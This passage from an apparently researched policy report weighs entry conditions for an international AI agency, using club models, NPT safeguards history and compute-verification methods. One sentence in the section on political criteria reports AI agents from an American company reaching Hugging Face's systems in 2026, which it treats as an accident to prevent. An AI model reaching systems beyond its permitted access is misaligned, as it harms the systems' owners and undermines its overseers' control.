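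The researchers did draw testable predictions from their reading. They expected WAICO to attract mostly developing countries, impose no political condition and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which defines itself by human rights and shared democratic values. The first prediction has held up. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the car and technology site Supercar Blondie, has the only full list of the original 29 signatories, but the list matches the names that the Chinese ministry and the RCC gave. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Cuba and Myanmar, and no member of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich democracies. The ministry's summary is consistent with the second prediction, though a summary can omit conditions.

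WAICO's membership overlaps little with the Global Partnership's, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. These governments evidently saw no conflict between a body whose stated basis is shared values and one that sets no such condition. Signing up to both was easy because neither requires much, and it would be harder if one of them required access to data centres.

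Researchers can't tell from the signatures why states joined, either. WAICO's members may have liked the absence of a values test, or they may have wanted Chinese technology or good relations with Beijing. To separate these motives, researchers would need to compare two organizations that differed only in their entry rule, and to see members face a duty they would rather avoid. Neither WAICO's members nor Pax Silica's have faced such a duty yet.

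### The case for political criteria

A political criterion concerns how a state is governed, for example whether it holds free elections, has independent courts or respects human rights. The OECD asks candidates to share its members' values, and the EU requires them to be democracies. An AI agency might set a similar condition.

Trust is one reason to limit who can join. Inspectors would learn where the most valuable data centres are, how well guarded they are, and perhaps how to make a model do something dangerous. Laboratories will not want a hostile intelligence service to get that information through a member's seat on the council. Governments that already share secrets would find it easier to start, which is one reason Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project begins with allies.

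Governments can also misuse AI themselves. Suppose an agency rewards members with chips, and one member uses them to identify everyone who attends a protest. An inspector with a purely technical mandate would have nothing to report if the data centre was on the agency's list, every training run was below the limit and every model weight was secure. The agency would still have helped a police state by delivering the chips it had promised.

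The third reason is that domestic institutions can catch what inspectors miss. An engineer who discovers a secret training run needs someone safe to tell. In a country with a free press, independent courts and an opposition party, several people might act on the information. Where the government controls all of these, the agency depends almost entirely on what its own inspectors can find.

### The case against them

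The strongest objection to a political test is that it could exclude China. An agency that admitted only democracies would then leave a large share of the dangerous work uninspected. If the United States were reluctant to slow down while China remained outside, the agency could end up without either country.

Excluded states may also build their own organization. Political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this competitive regime creation, and Guey and colleagues think WAICO is an example. They describe states that "felt like guests rather than members" in the existing bodies. In Shanghai, António Guterres similarly argued for open membership, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reported. Two agencies with different standards would be a problem if a laboratory could choose the more lenient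 one.

Political tests are also easy to apply selectively. A "shared values" test lets existing members admit a useful autocracy and reject an inconvenient democracy, especially when each member has a veto. Pax Silica shows that strategic interests can quickly outweigh political ones, though it never promised to admit only democracies. If an agency made that promise and then admitted an oil-rich monarchy with large data centres, China could reasonably argue that the rule had always been meant to exclude China.

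Being a democracy does not make a country's AI laboratories safe. The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026 came from an American company, and the United States would have passed most political tests for membership at the time. A democracy may be more likely to discover such an accident and punish someone for it, but the agency's job is to prevent it.

These objections matter more for an inspectorate than for a joint development project. Partners who build AGI together have to trust one another with the finished system, whereas an inspectorate can limit what each member learns. If only its technical staff see the detailed findings, as is largely the case with nuclear inspections, members need to trust the staff more than they need to trust one another.

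### Are technical conditions neutral?

A technical condition concerns chips, laboratories and the rules that apply to them. A state might have to declare its large data centres or show that its regulator can stop a training run. The same conditions can apply to the United States and China, and a government can meet them without changing how it chooses its leaders. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes the United States, China, Russia and Iran on this basis. Technical conditions also address the danger more directly, because a model's ability to break into a hospital's computers doesn't depend on who governs the country where it was trained.

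Technical entry rules are less neutral than they look, because somebody has to choose the threshold. A limit on training compute falls mainly on the few countries with leading laboratories, while a requirement to employ skilled model evaluators would mainly burden poor countries. Founders who wanted to keep out a rival could choose technical requirements that it would struggle to meet, without giving a political reason.

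Governments can also mean different things by the same words. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance includes safety and controllability among its principles, and Western governments often talk about safety too, but a censor might count a chatbot that criticizes the ruling party as unsafe. Anna Jobin and colleagues read 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what they meant, as Guey and colleagues point out. An entry condition would therefore have to name the dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the test for it.

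Some technical conditions depend on political facts. A state can promise that its regulator is independent, but the promise means little if the president can dismiss the regulator for reporting an undeclared cluster. A compute declaration is more believable when companies, journalists and courts can contradict it. The agency could make up for weak domestic checks with more intrusive inspections, but a secretive government is likely to resist them.

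A workable compromise might be to require only the domestic protections that inspections need, without setting conditions on the rest of a state's political system. The agency could require members to let inspectors interview laboratory staff in private, protect anyone who reports a violation, and give the regulator a fixed term in office. Access to the most capable chips could carry separate conditions on surveillance, so that a government that refused those conditions would still have to accept inspectors. China would probably find private interviews harder to accept than a list of data centres, and American companies might object to them too. But the agency could explain why its work required them, which would be much harder to do for a general test of shared values.

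## What models of clubs predict about strict entry conditions

A government offered membership has to weigh the benefits of joining against the burden of meeting the entry condition. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this choice for climate treaties, trade organizations and military alliances. The best-known models predate any proposal for an AI agency, but they explain why a stricter condition can leave an organization with fewer members and less influence on how states behave.

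### The joining rule

A state joins when the membership benefit, B, is at least as large as the cost of meeting the condition, c.

If an agency made AI safer for the whole world, states that stayed out would be safer too, so that safety would not count towards B. The cost c covers whatever the state gives up by complying, such as money for a regulator, secrets that inspectors might learn, or profits from banned research. The cost is zero for a state that already does what the condition requires.

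Suppose ten states have costs of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and membership is worth the same to each of them.

| Offer | Costs of the states that join | States that join | States that change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B = 2.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B = 4.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 5 |
| B = 2.5, with aid that cuts every cost by 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 5 |

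When B is 0.5, the condition only screens. The agency's three members comply perfectly, but the agency has changed nothing. When B is 4.5, the condition constrains five states. Members comply perfectly in every row, so compliance alone cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

Aid brings in the same states as the larger benefit, possibly for less money. Raising B from 2.5 to 4.5 means giving eight members an extra 2 each, or 16 in all. The aid costs at most 8, because three of the members need none and two need only 1. If the founders knew every state's cost, they could pay 0.5 to the state with a cost of 3 and 1.5 to the state with a cost of 4, and get the same result for 2. But states know their own costs better than the founders do, and each would have a reason to exaggerate them.

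The founders could also make the condition more or less strict. Suppose costs rise in proportion to strictness, and a state's cost measures how much it changes. At B = 2.5, the original condition produces 4 units of change from three states. If the condition were half as strict, eight states would join and produce 5.5 units. If it were three times as strict, only the three states that already comply would join, so it would produce no change.

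### Penalties for staying outside

Climate policy also benefits outsiders, and *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) calculates how much this discourages countries from cutting emissions. In its basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by the country's share of world output. Ten countries of equal size would each set a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average would be about 12 percent of the efficient price.

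Treaties without penalties do only slightly better. When two countries form a coalition, each takes account of damage to the other as well as to itself, and both gain. As more countries join, the agreed carbon price rises further above what each would choose alone, making it more tempting to leave. If all countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox.

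William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested 44 versions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent, in a model that divides the world into 15 regions.

In one of his examples, all the other high-income countries are members and the minimum price is $25 a ton. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining, mostly at the expense of the remaining outsiders. In the joining rule, c is $8.2 billion and B is $52.3 billion, the sum of the loss avoided and the gain.

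Across the 44 versions, no region joined without a tariff. At a minimum carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, while a $50 minimum needed about 5 percent. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower under the $100 minimum than under the $50 one. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and because so few joined, outsiders faced it in fewer markets.

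The regions that had the most to give up were the least likely to join. Canada joined in 88 percent of the versions with a tariff, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa, which has a carbon-intensive economy, in 45 percent.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs and that members do not pay one another. Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. The models leave out payments because arguments over how to share the gains can break up a coalition. If three countries agree to split 300 equally, two of them can do better by taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80, and any new split can be upset in the same way. The aid in the ten-state example avoids this problem only because nobody in the example has to pay for it.

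### Conditions that reveal intentions

In Nordhaus's model every member keeps its promises. Founders of an inspectorate could not count on that, so they might use entry conditions to find out which applicants meant to cooperate. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjectured that institutions make membership more restrictive when they are uncertain about what states want. Andrew Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applied the idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Candidates were expected to put their armed forces under civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours. A government that wanted peace could do this without giving up much, but one that hoped to take a neighbour's territory would have had to abandon its plans.

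Suppose membership has a benefit of 4, and the condition imposes a burden of 2 on a cooperative state and 6 on an uncooperative one. Only the cooperative state joins, so its decision reveals its intentions. If the burden were the same for both states, a burden of 3 would let both in and a burden of 5 would keep both out. The condition therefore has to be harder for the states that members want to exclude than for the others.

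Inspections might help test a state's intentions on AI, because a state hiding a training run has more to lose from them than one with nothing to hide. Giving up frontier training would be a much worse test, because what a state loses by doing so depends mainly on the size of its AI industry.

Kydd also described how NATO's enlargement built trust with its new members but damaged trust with Russia, which saw a military alliance moving closer. An AI agency that began with American allies and admitted China's neighbours one by one could damage trust with China in the same way, even if every entry condition were purely technical.

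### Whom to admit first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that an organization can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with the most committed states and admitting others later than by inviting everyone at the beginning. Reluctant states can weaken the original rules if they help write them, but if they join later they have to accept the rules that already exist.

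The advantage of starting with only the states that want strict rules depends on how members can change those rules later. Suppose three states want 20 inspections a year and four want five. If all seven start the agency together and decide by simple majority, they will choose five. If the three stricter states start it alone, they will choose 20. If changing the rules takes a two-thirds majority, the other four won't have enough votes to lower the number after they join, because four votes out of seven is only 57 percent. Under a simple majority, they could cut it to five once all four had joined. The four must also want membership enough to accept 20 inspections, so the stricter states need something valuable to offer.

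Committed founders may also do better if they can turn applicants away. *The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes* compared rules in a climate model with twelve world regions. Exclusive membership, where existing members decide who enters, led to better outcomes than letting any region join, and unanimous decisions worked better than majority votes. Members of a coalition that works well only at its current size can keep it stable by refusing outsiders who want to join. The power to refuse applicants is less useful to an agency that needs particular states to join.

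Unanimity also affects how much applicants reform. Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, showed that powerful states can gain from it, even though it lets weak members demand something in return for their consent. An applicant that does not know how much reform will satisfy every member may do more than necessary to be safe.

For example, suppose that a modest reform costs the applicant 2 and has an even chance of satisfying everyone, while an ambitious reform costs 5 and is certain to succeed. If membership is worth 10, the modest reform yields 3 on average and the ambitious one yields 5, so the applicant chooses the ambitious one. If membership is worth only 5, the modest reform yields 0.5 on average and the ambitious one yields nothing, so the applicant chooses the modest one.

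An earlier version of the argument, Schneider and Urpelainen (2009), described these predictions as consistent with the growth of existing institutions. That consistency is fairly weak evidence for the model, because founders who only wanted to look legitimate might also have chosen unanimity.

For an AI agency, uncertainty about admission would probably help most with applicants that badly wanted chips, but it could put off a state that was already reluctant. When B is 4.5, a state with a cost of 4 will join if it is sure of admission. If it has to comply first and then has only an even chance of getting in, its expected benefit is 2.25, which is below its cost, so it will not apply.

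### When one holdout has most of the compute

Counting members in the ten-state example gives every state equal weight. Suppose the state with a cost of 9 holds 60 percent of the world's AI compute, the state with a cost of 6 holds 20 percent, and the other eight hold 2.5 percent each. At B = 4.5, those eight join, but the agency covers only 20 percent of the compute.

In AI, states with more compute probably do face higher costs from the condition. To attract the largest state by raising the benefit B, the founders would have to raise it to 9 for every member. A special payment of 4.5 to that state would be much cheaper and would bring coverage to 80 percent. But the state with a cost of 6 could then ask for its own payment, and states that had joined without one might feel cheated. The founders could instead excuse the largest state from half of the condition, which would lower its cost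 to 4.5 but leave some of its most dangerous work unregulated.

The holdout may also control what the agency can offer. If 3 of the 4.5 units of benefit come from access to chips that the holdout designs, B falls to 1.5 without it. Only five states then join, two of them change their behaviour, and the agency covers 12.5 percent of the compute. In Nordhaus's model, a club with a carbon price of $100 likewise attracted too few countries for its penalty to be effective.

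The approach of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, which starts with the most committed states, has a problem in the case of AI. If the 32 states behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal founded an agency with strict rules, most of them would have few chips to withhold from outsiders. The United States and China would later face demanding terms that they had not helped to write, and they would gain very little by joining. The founders of an AI agency may have to begin with the states that matter most, even if those states are less committed.

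Work can also move to countries that stay out. A carbon tax in one country shifts some production and emissions to others, which strengthens the incentive to free-ride (Bourany 2024). If members banned large training runs, researchers and investors could similarly move to a country that still allowed such runs. That country would then have even more to lose by joining.

Penalties would also be harder to use than in Nordhaus's model. His tariffs make money for the countries that impose them, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sales. Trager and colleagues' plan to ban imports of AI products from uncertified states is closer to a tariff, but a ban brings in no revenue, and members would have to give up products that might be hard to replace. The United States could also retaliate.

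The small coalition paradox may be less of a problem for AI than for the climate. No two countries produce most of the world's emissions, but a stable agreement between two countries could cover most frontier AI. Nordhaus suggested that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be a small, stable coalition. Whether one is possible for AI depends on how each country's cost changes when the other joins.

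Suppose the costs of 6 and 9 apply only if the rival stays outside, and both fall to 4 if the two states join together. At B = 4.5, neither state would join first, but both would be willing to join at the same time. A treaty that took effect only once both had ratified it would solve the problem. But if each government saw the other's restraint as a chance to pull ahead, its cost would rise when the other joined, and joining together would not help. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI may find that its cost falls when its rival joins, while one that expects AI to bring lasting military superiority is more likely to find that its cost rises.

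### The numbers nobody has

Models are good at showing the direction of each factor's effect. If nothing else changes, neither a larger membership benefit nor aid will reduce the number of members. Models also show when a factor can have the opposite effect from the one founders might expect, as when strict conditions drive members away.

Models of clubs do not give founders values for B and c. Nordhaus had data on output, emissions and trade, and engineering estimates of what it costs to cut emissions. He still had to test estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide that ranged from $12.50 to $100. Founders of an AI agency would have to guess what access to chips is worth to China and what the United States would lose by halting its largest training runs. Both figures depend partly on what future AI models will be able to do, and the governments may disagree about that.

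States may also care about things these calculations omit. Davis and Wilf (2017) argue in *Joining the Club* that political ties, more than the gains from trade cooperation, determined which countries joined the world trade system. If the same is true of AI, B would include the value of pleasing a powerful ally, and a government might accept a condition from Washington that it would refuse from Beijing.

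Costs also change over time. A country with no frontier laboratory gives up nothing today by promising never to train a frontier model. If it had a large AI industry ten years later, the promise would constrain it, and its cost might rise from 0 to 9 while B stayed at 4.5. By the joining rule, the country would then be better off leaving.

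## Accepting inspections and declarations: the nuclear safeguards record

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to let foreign inspectors check its nuclear material. Most of them joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) first and settled the terms of inspection afterwards, sometimes decades later. An AI agency that wanted compute declarations and access to data centres would have to decide whether to allow the same delay.

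### Joining first, inspectors later

A state joins the NPT by depositing a document with the United States, Britain or Russia, without a vote or prior inspection. Its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons applies from that day. By then, Article III also requires it to have started negotiating a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its declared nuclear material under international inspection. The agreement must take effect within 18 months. The state then has at most two months to send the IAEA a list of its material, which inspectors check on site.

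This sequence went badly wrong in North Korea. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had promised to build it nuclear power stations if it did. Its safeguards agreement was due by mid-1987. The IAEA allowed another 18 months because it had sent the wrong form, but North Korea missed that deadline too. It said it would not accept inspectors while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, after the United States had withdrawn those weapons. By then, a North Korean reactor that could make plutonium had been running without inspections for about six years.

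In its first declaration to the IAEA, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors caught the false declaration within a year, but they had arrived too late to establish how much plutonium the country had made.

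The Soviet Union offered North Korea nuclear power stations for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so North Korea could claim them before any inspector arrived. The Soviet Union collapsed before it built the power stations. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it released chips to a state as soon as the state signed.

Most long delays in bringing safeguards agreements into force have been harmless. Guinea-Bissau joined the NPT in 1976, and its agreement took effect in June 2022, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties*. The country has no enrichment plant, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Somalia joined in 1970, and the IAEA dates its agreement to 10 April 2026. The NPT sets no penalty for missing the deadline for these agreements.

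Founders of an AI agency could close the gap between joining and inspection by starting a state's membership only when its inspection agreement takes effect. Under that rule, North Korea would probably have stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and would have had no commitment to break. The case for waiting is stronger in AI, because a country with large data centres could train many models in the 18 months the treaty allows for bringing an agreement into force.

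### What the first agreements missed

The IAEA's model text for comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, dates from 1972. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The state keeps accounts of the material and gives the IAEA the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect in time whether a state has diverted roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

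Routine inspectors could normally visit only agreed points in facilities the state had declared. Iraq took advantage of this. It joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted regular inspections at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the routine inspectors had never entered.

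The IAEA had been checking Iraq's list without being able to tell whether it was complete. The agency responded first by using its existing powers more fully. Under the old rules, a state normally had to describe a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. From 1992 the agency asked for the design as soon as the government decided to build.

The IAEA's larger change was the Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access so that they can look for undeclared activity. A state with a Protocol must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. They can also swab surfaces for uranium particles,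 which are very hard to clean away.

Once a state's Protocol is in force, the IAEA can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, but the first came about four years after its Protocol took effect. Since even a cooperative country with an excellent regulator waited that long, an AI agency could not expect one round of inspections to settle whether a new member was hiding anything.

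### Why the Protocol stayed optional

By 1997 most states had concluded their safeguards agreements, and the IAEA could not rewrite them on its own. The Protocol therefore needed each state's consent. Egypt objected to taking on new duties while Israel remained outside the NPT. Brazil wanted to protect its centrifuge technology and already had a system of mutual inspections with Argentina, described in Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Many governments also thought it unfair to ask more of them while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

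Exporters have supplied some of the pressure that the treaty lacks. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, made comprehensive safeguards a condition for major exports to states without nuclear weapons, though it later exempted India. Since 2011 it has also required buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, to have a Protocol or, for the time being, a regional arrangement like the one between Brazil and Argentina. Australia also requires a Protocol from countries without nuclear weapons that buy its uranium.

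Conditions on nuclear exports work only on states that need to buy. Brazil has its own uranium and centrifuges, so suppliers have little to withhold. Export conditions on AI chips would similarly have much more effect on a country that depends on American chips than on one that makes its own, as China increasingly does.

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). About a quarter still had no Protocol 28 years after it was introduced. The total includes the five recognized nuclear powers, which have special agreements, and states outside the NPT. The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol rose from 138 to 140 after Guinea and Somalia completed theirs in 2026, according to the Permanent Mission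 of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会* (2026). Equatorial Guinea appears to be the only NPT party without nuclear weapons that still has no safeguards agreement.

Supporters of the Protocol want every party to adopt it. The five-yearly NPT Review Conference is an obvious place to press for this, but it works by consensus. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran rejected. The next conference is in 2031.

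An AI agency would probably need to change its inspection methods much more often than the IAEA. Its founders could allow updates to technical rules without asking every member to ratify them again, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for parts of its annexes. Governments would then be accepting inspections whose details they could not fully predict, and some might refuse to join for that reason.

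### States with little to inspect

Many states that accept inspections have almost nothing to inspect. Since the 1970s, states with less than about a kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium, have been able to add a small quantities protocol that suspends most of the detailed duties in their safeguards agreement. As of June 2025, 99 states had one, more than half of the roughly 183 states with comprehensive agreements.

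These states give up almost nothing by joining, so the system constrains fewer governments than the high number of safeguards agreements suggests. The same would be true of compute declarations, since many countries have few advanced chips.

The original small quantities protocol exempted states from too much. It suspended both the state's first report of its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the agency had to trust the state's claim that it had little. The IAEA's board introduced a stricter version in 2005, but the original stayed in force wherever a government did not agree to change it. Thirteen states still had the original in June 2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol for years while it built its first research reactor, and gave it up only recently.

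An AI agency could excuse states with few chips from regular reporting, but it should still require a first declaration and keep the right to visit. Otherwise a government could buy a large cluster after joining and keep an exemption it no longer qualifies for.

### Iran's declared sites

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the board adopted another resolution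 on Iran's nuclear programme.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report, lists 22 declared facilities and one smaller location, of which inspectors reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the period covered. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent before the first attacks. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb. The agency does not know where the uranium is now.

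The board passed another resolution on 10 June 2026 demanding a full account of the stockpile. The vote was 21 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran maintains that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. On 23 November a senior lawmaker said parliament was ready to legislate for withdrawal from the NPT if the state decided on it (TASS, *Iran's Parliament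 ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

Iran's record shows that a state can keep inspectors out even when a binding agreement requires it to admit them. It may also make governments hesitate to declare their data centres, because Israel and the United States bombed facilities that Iran had declared, and a government may worry that its own list will be used to choose targets. The worry would be greater if the treaty provided for military strikes, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Leaving the largest sites off the list would do little to protect them, since they are visible from space and need large power connections. Smaller or hardened sites would lose more protection by being declared.

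### What a compute declaration would list

An opening compute declaration would serve the same purpose as a state's first nuclear report. It would record the type, number, owner and location of the country's advanced chips, and ideally their serial numbers. It would include chips in warehouses, because a government could otherwise leave out a cluster by delaying its installation. It would also list each large data centre, with its operator and power supply, and each recent training run above an agreed size, with its developer, dates and total compute.

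The experience with Iraq suggests that declarations should also cover chip factories, sales to other countries, large amounts of computing power that local companies rent abroad, and data centres still in planning. As under the IAEA's rule on early design information, a government could report a new data centre when it approves construction, which would give the agency time to install monitoring equipment before the chips arrive.

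Inspectors would also have to visit data centers much more often than they visit most nuclear facilities. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to complete each technical path to a weapon and inspects the shorter paths more intensively. It treats any path of up to two years as near term. A thousand H100s could reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about 12 days, and an annual visit could easily miss a run that short.

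### Checks before entry and after

Existing members could check some of a candidate's activities without its permission before voting on its admission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, examines ten ways of detecting unauthorized training or data centres. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers require little or no access. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the state's agreement, while chip location tracking and chip-based reporting would require rules about hardware.

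| Part of the declaration | Before entry | After entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare with sales, customs and export-licence records | Count chips and match serial numbers | Smuggled or locally made chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits, power connections | Site visits and meter readings | Small sites look ordinary |
| Training runs | Published claims and voluntary disclosure | Developers' logs, monitoring devices, staff interviews | A developer could split or disguise a run |
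| Future sites | Construction plans and chip orders | Required notice before building | Plans can change quickly |

For example, suppose a candidate declares one data centre with 20,000 H100s. Allowing for servers and cooling, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site should draw about 28 megawatts at full load. If the power company's records show 45 megawatts, the extra power could run about 12,000 more chips. There might be an innocent explanation, such as other computers in the same building, but members would know to ask about the difference before admitting the candidate.

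Power use is much less helpful for finding small clusters. A thousand H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts, which a factory could easily hide. Electricity records also can't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Newer chips do more calculations per unit of electricity, so inspectors need to know which chips a site has before they can estimate its computing power from its electricity use.

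Sales records are a better starting point because a few companies design and manufacture most advanced AI chips, but the records are less useful after chips change hands. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. With this much uncertainty, a declaration could match the official records and still leave out a large cluster.

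Most checks on training runs have to wait until a state has joined, because developers hold the evidence. A candidate state could volunteer for a trial inspection, as governments did at chemical plants while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. That would show whether inspectors could work at the site, although the state would probably offer the one where it expected the fewest problems.

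*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes six largely independent layers for continuous monitoring. They combine security features inside chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Chip counts and site visits can begin much sooner, so a declaration is a more realistic early condition than continuous monitoring of what the chips do.

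### Trade and military secrets

Inspections could expose a frontier AI developer's training methods, which are worth a great deal to competitors, and its model weights, which are worth even more. A thief who copied the weights could be running the model within days, while an inspector who has seen a centrifuge would still need specialized materials and years of engineering to build one.

Nuclear safeguards rules limit who receives information from inspections. The IAEA's older rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, allow specific findings to reach only the board and the staff who need them for their work. Comprehensive agreements contain a similar rule and let a state object to individual inspectors. These rules reduce the risk that inspections will expose a state's secrets, but governments can still abuse inspections. In the 1990s American intelligence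 used a UN weapons inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. China would have good reason to raise that case if an AI agency proposed sending Americans into its laboratories.

A second answer is to limit what inspectors see. The Additional Protocol allows "managed access", in which a state can cover sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA view the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. The two sides agreed to keep the machines largely hidden while the agency checked the uranium going in and out. Inspectors in a data centre could similarly count chips and read meters without looking at any code. This would confirm the number of chips but reveal little about whether a training run had broken the rules.

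Monitoring devices could narrow that gap by reporting only a run's total compute, or whether it stayed below a limit. Both sides would have to trust the device, and its host would worry about hidden functions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI noted that many ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but greater access, such as physical inspections, could often take their place. The methods ready today therefore tend to be the most intrusive, which gives developers the most reason to resist them.

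Nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on protecting military secrets because they mostly avoid the problem. The five recognized nuclear powers let the IAEA into selected civilian facilities under voluntary agreements, as the Arms Control Association explains, and its inspectors do not examine their arsenals. An AI agency would need much more access in the United States and China, because it would exist mainly to check their frontier models, and their armed forces use AI too. Either government might refuse to join if the agency's inspections covered military data centres, but exempting them would let a government move a banned training run into one. A partial solution would be to declare the number of chips in each military data centre and cap the total, without letting inspectors see what the chips do. The agency could then estimate how much training a government could hide there, but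 could not check whether any had taken place.

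## Giving up a technology to join, and exceptions for states that refused

Inspectors can check only the promises a state has made, and the most demanding promise is to give up a technology altogether. More than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India refused to, but in 2008 it still received much of the benefit of joining the treaty.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

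Under the NPT, a state that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear power, and every other member must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified as nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea later acquired weapons outside it.

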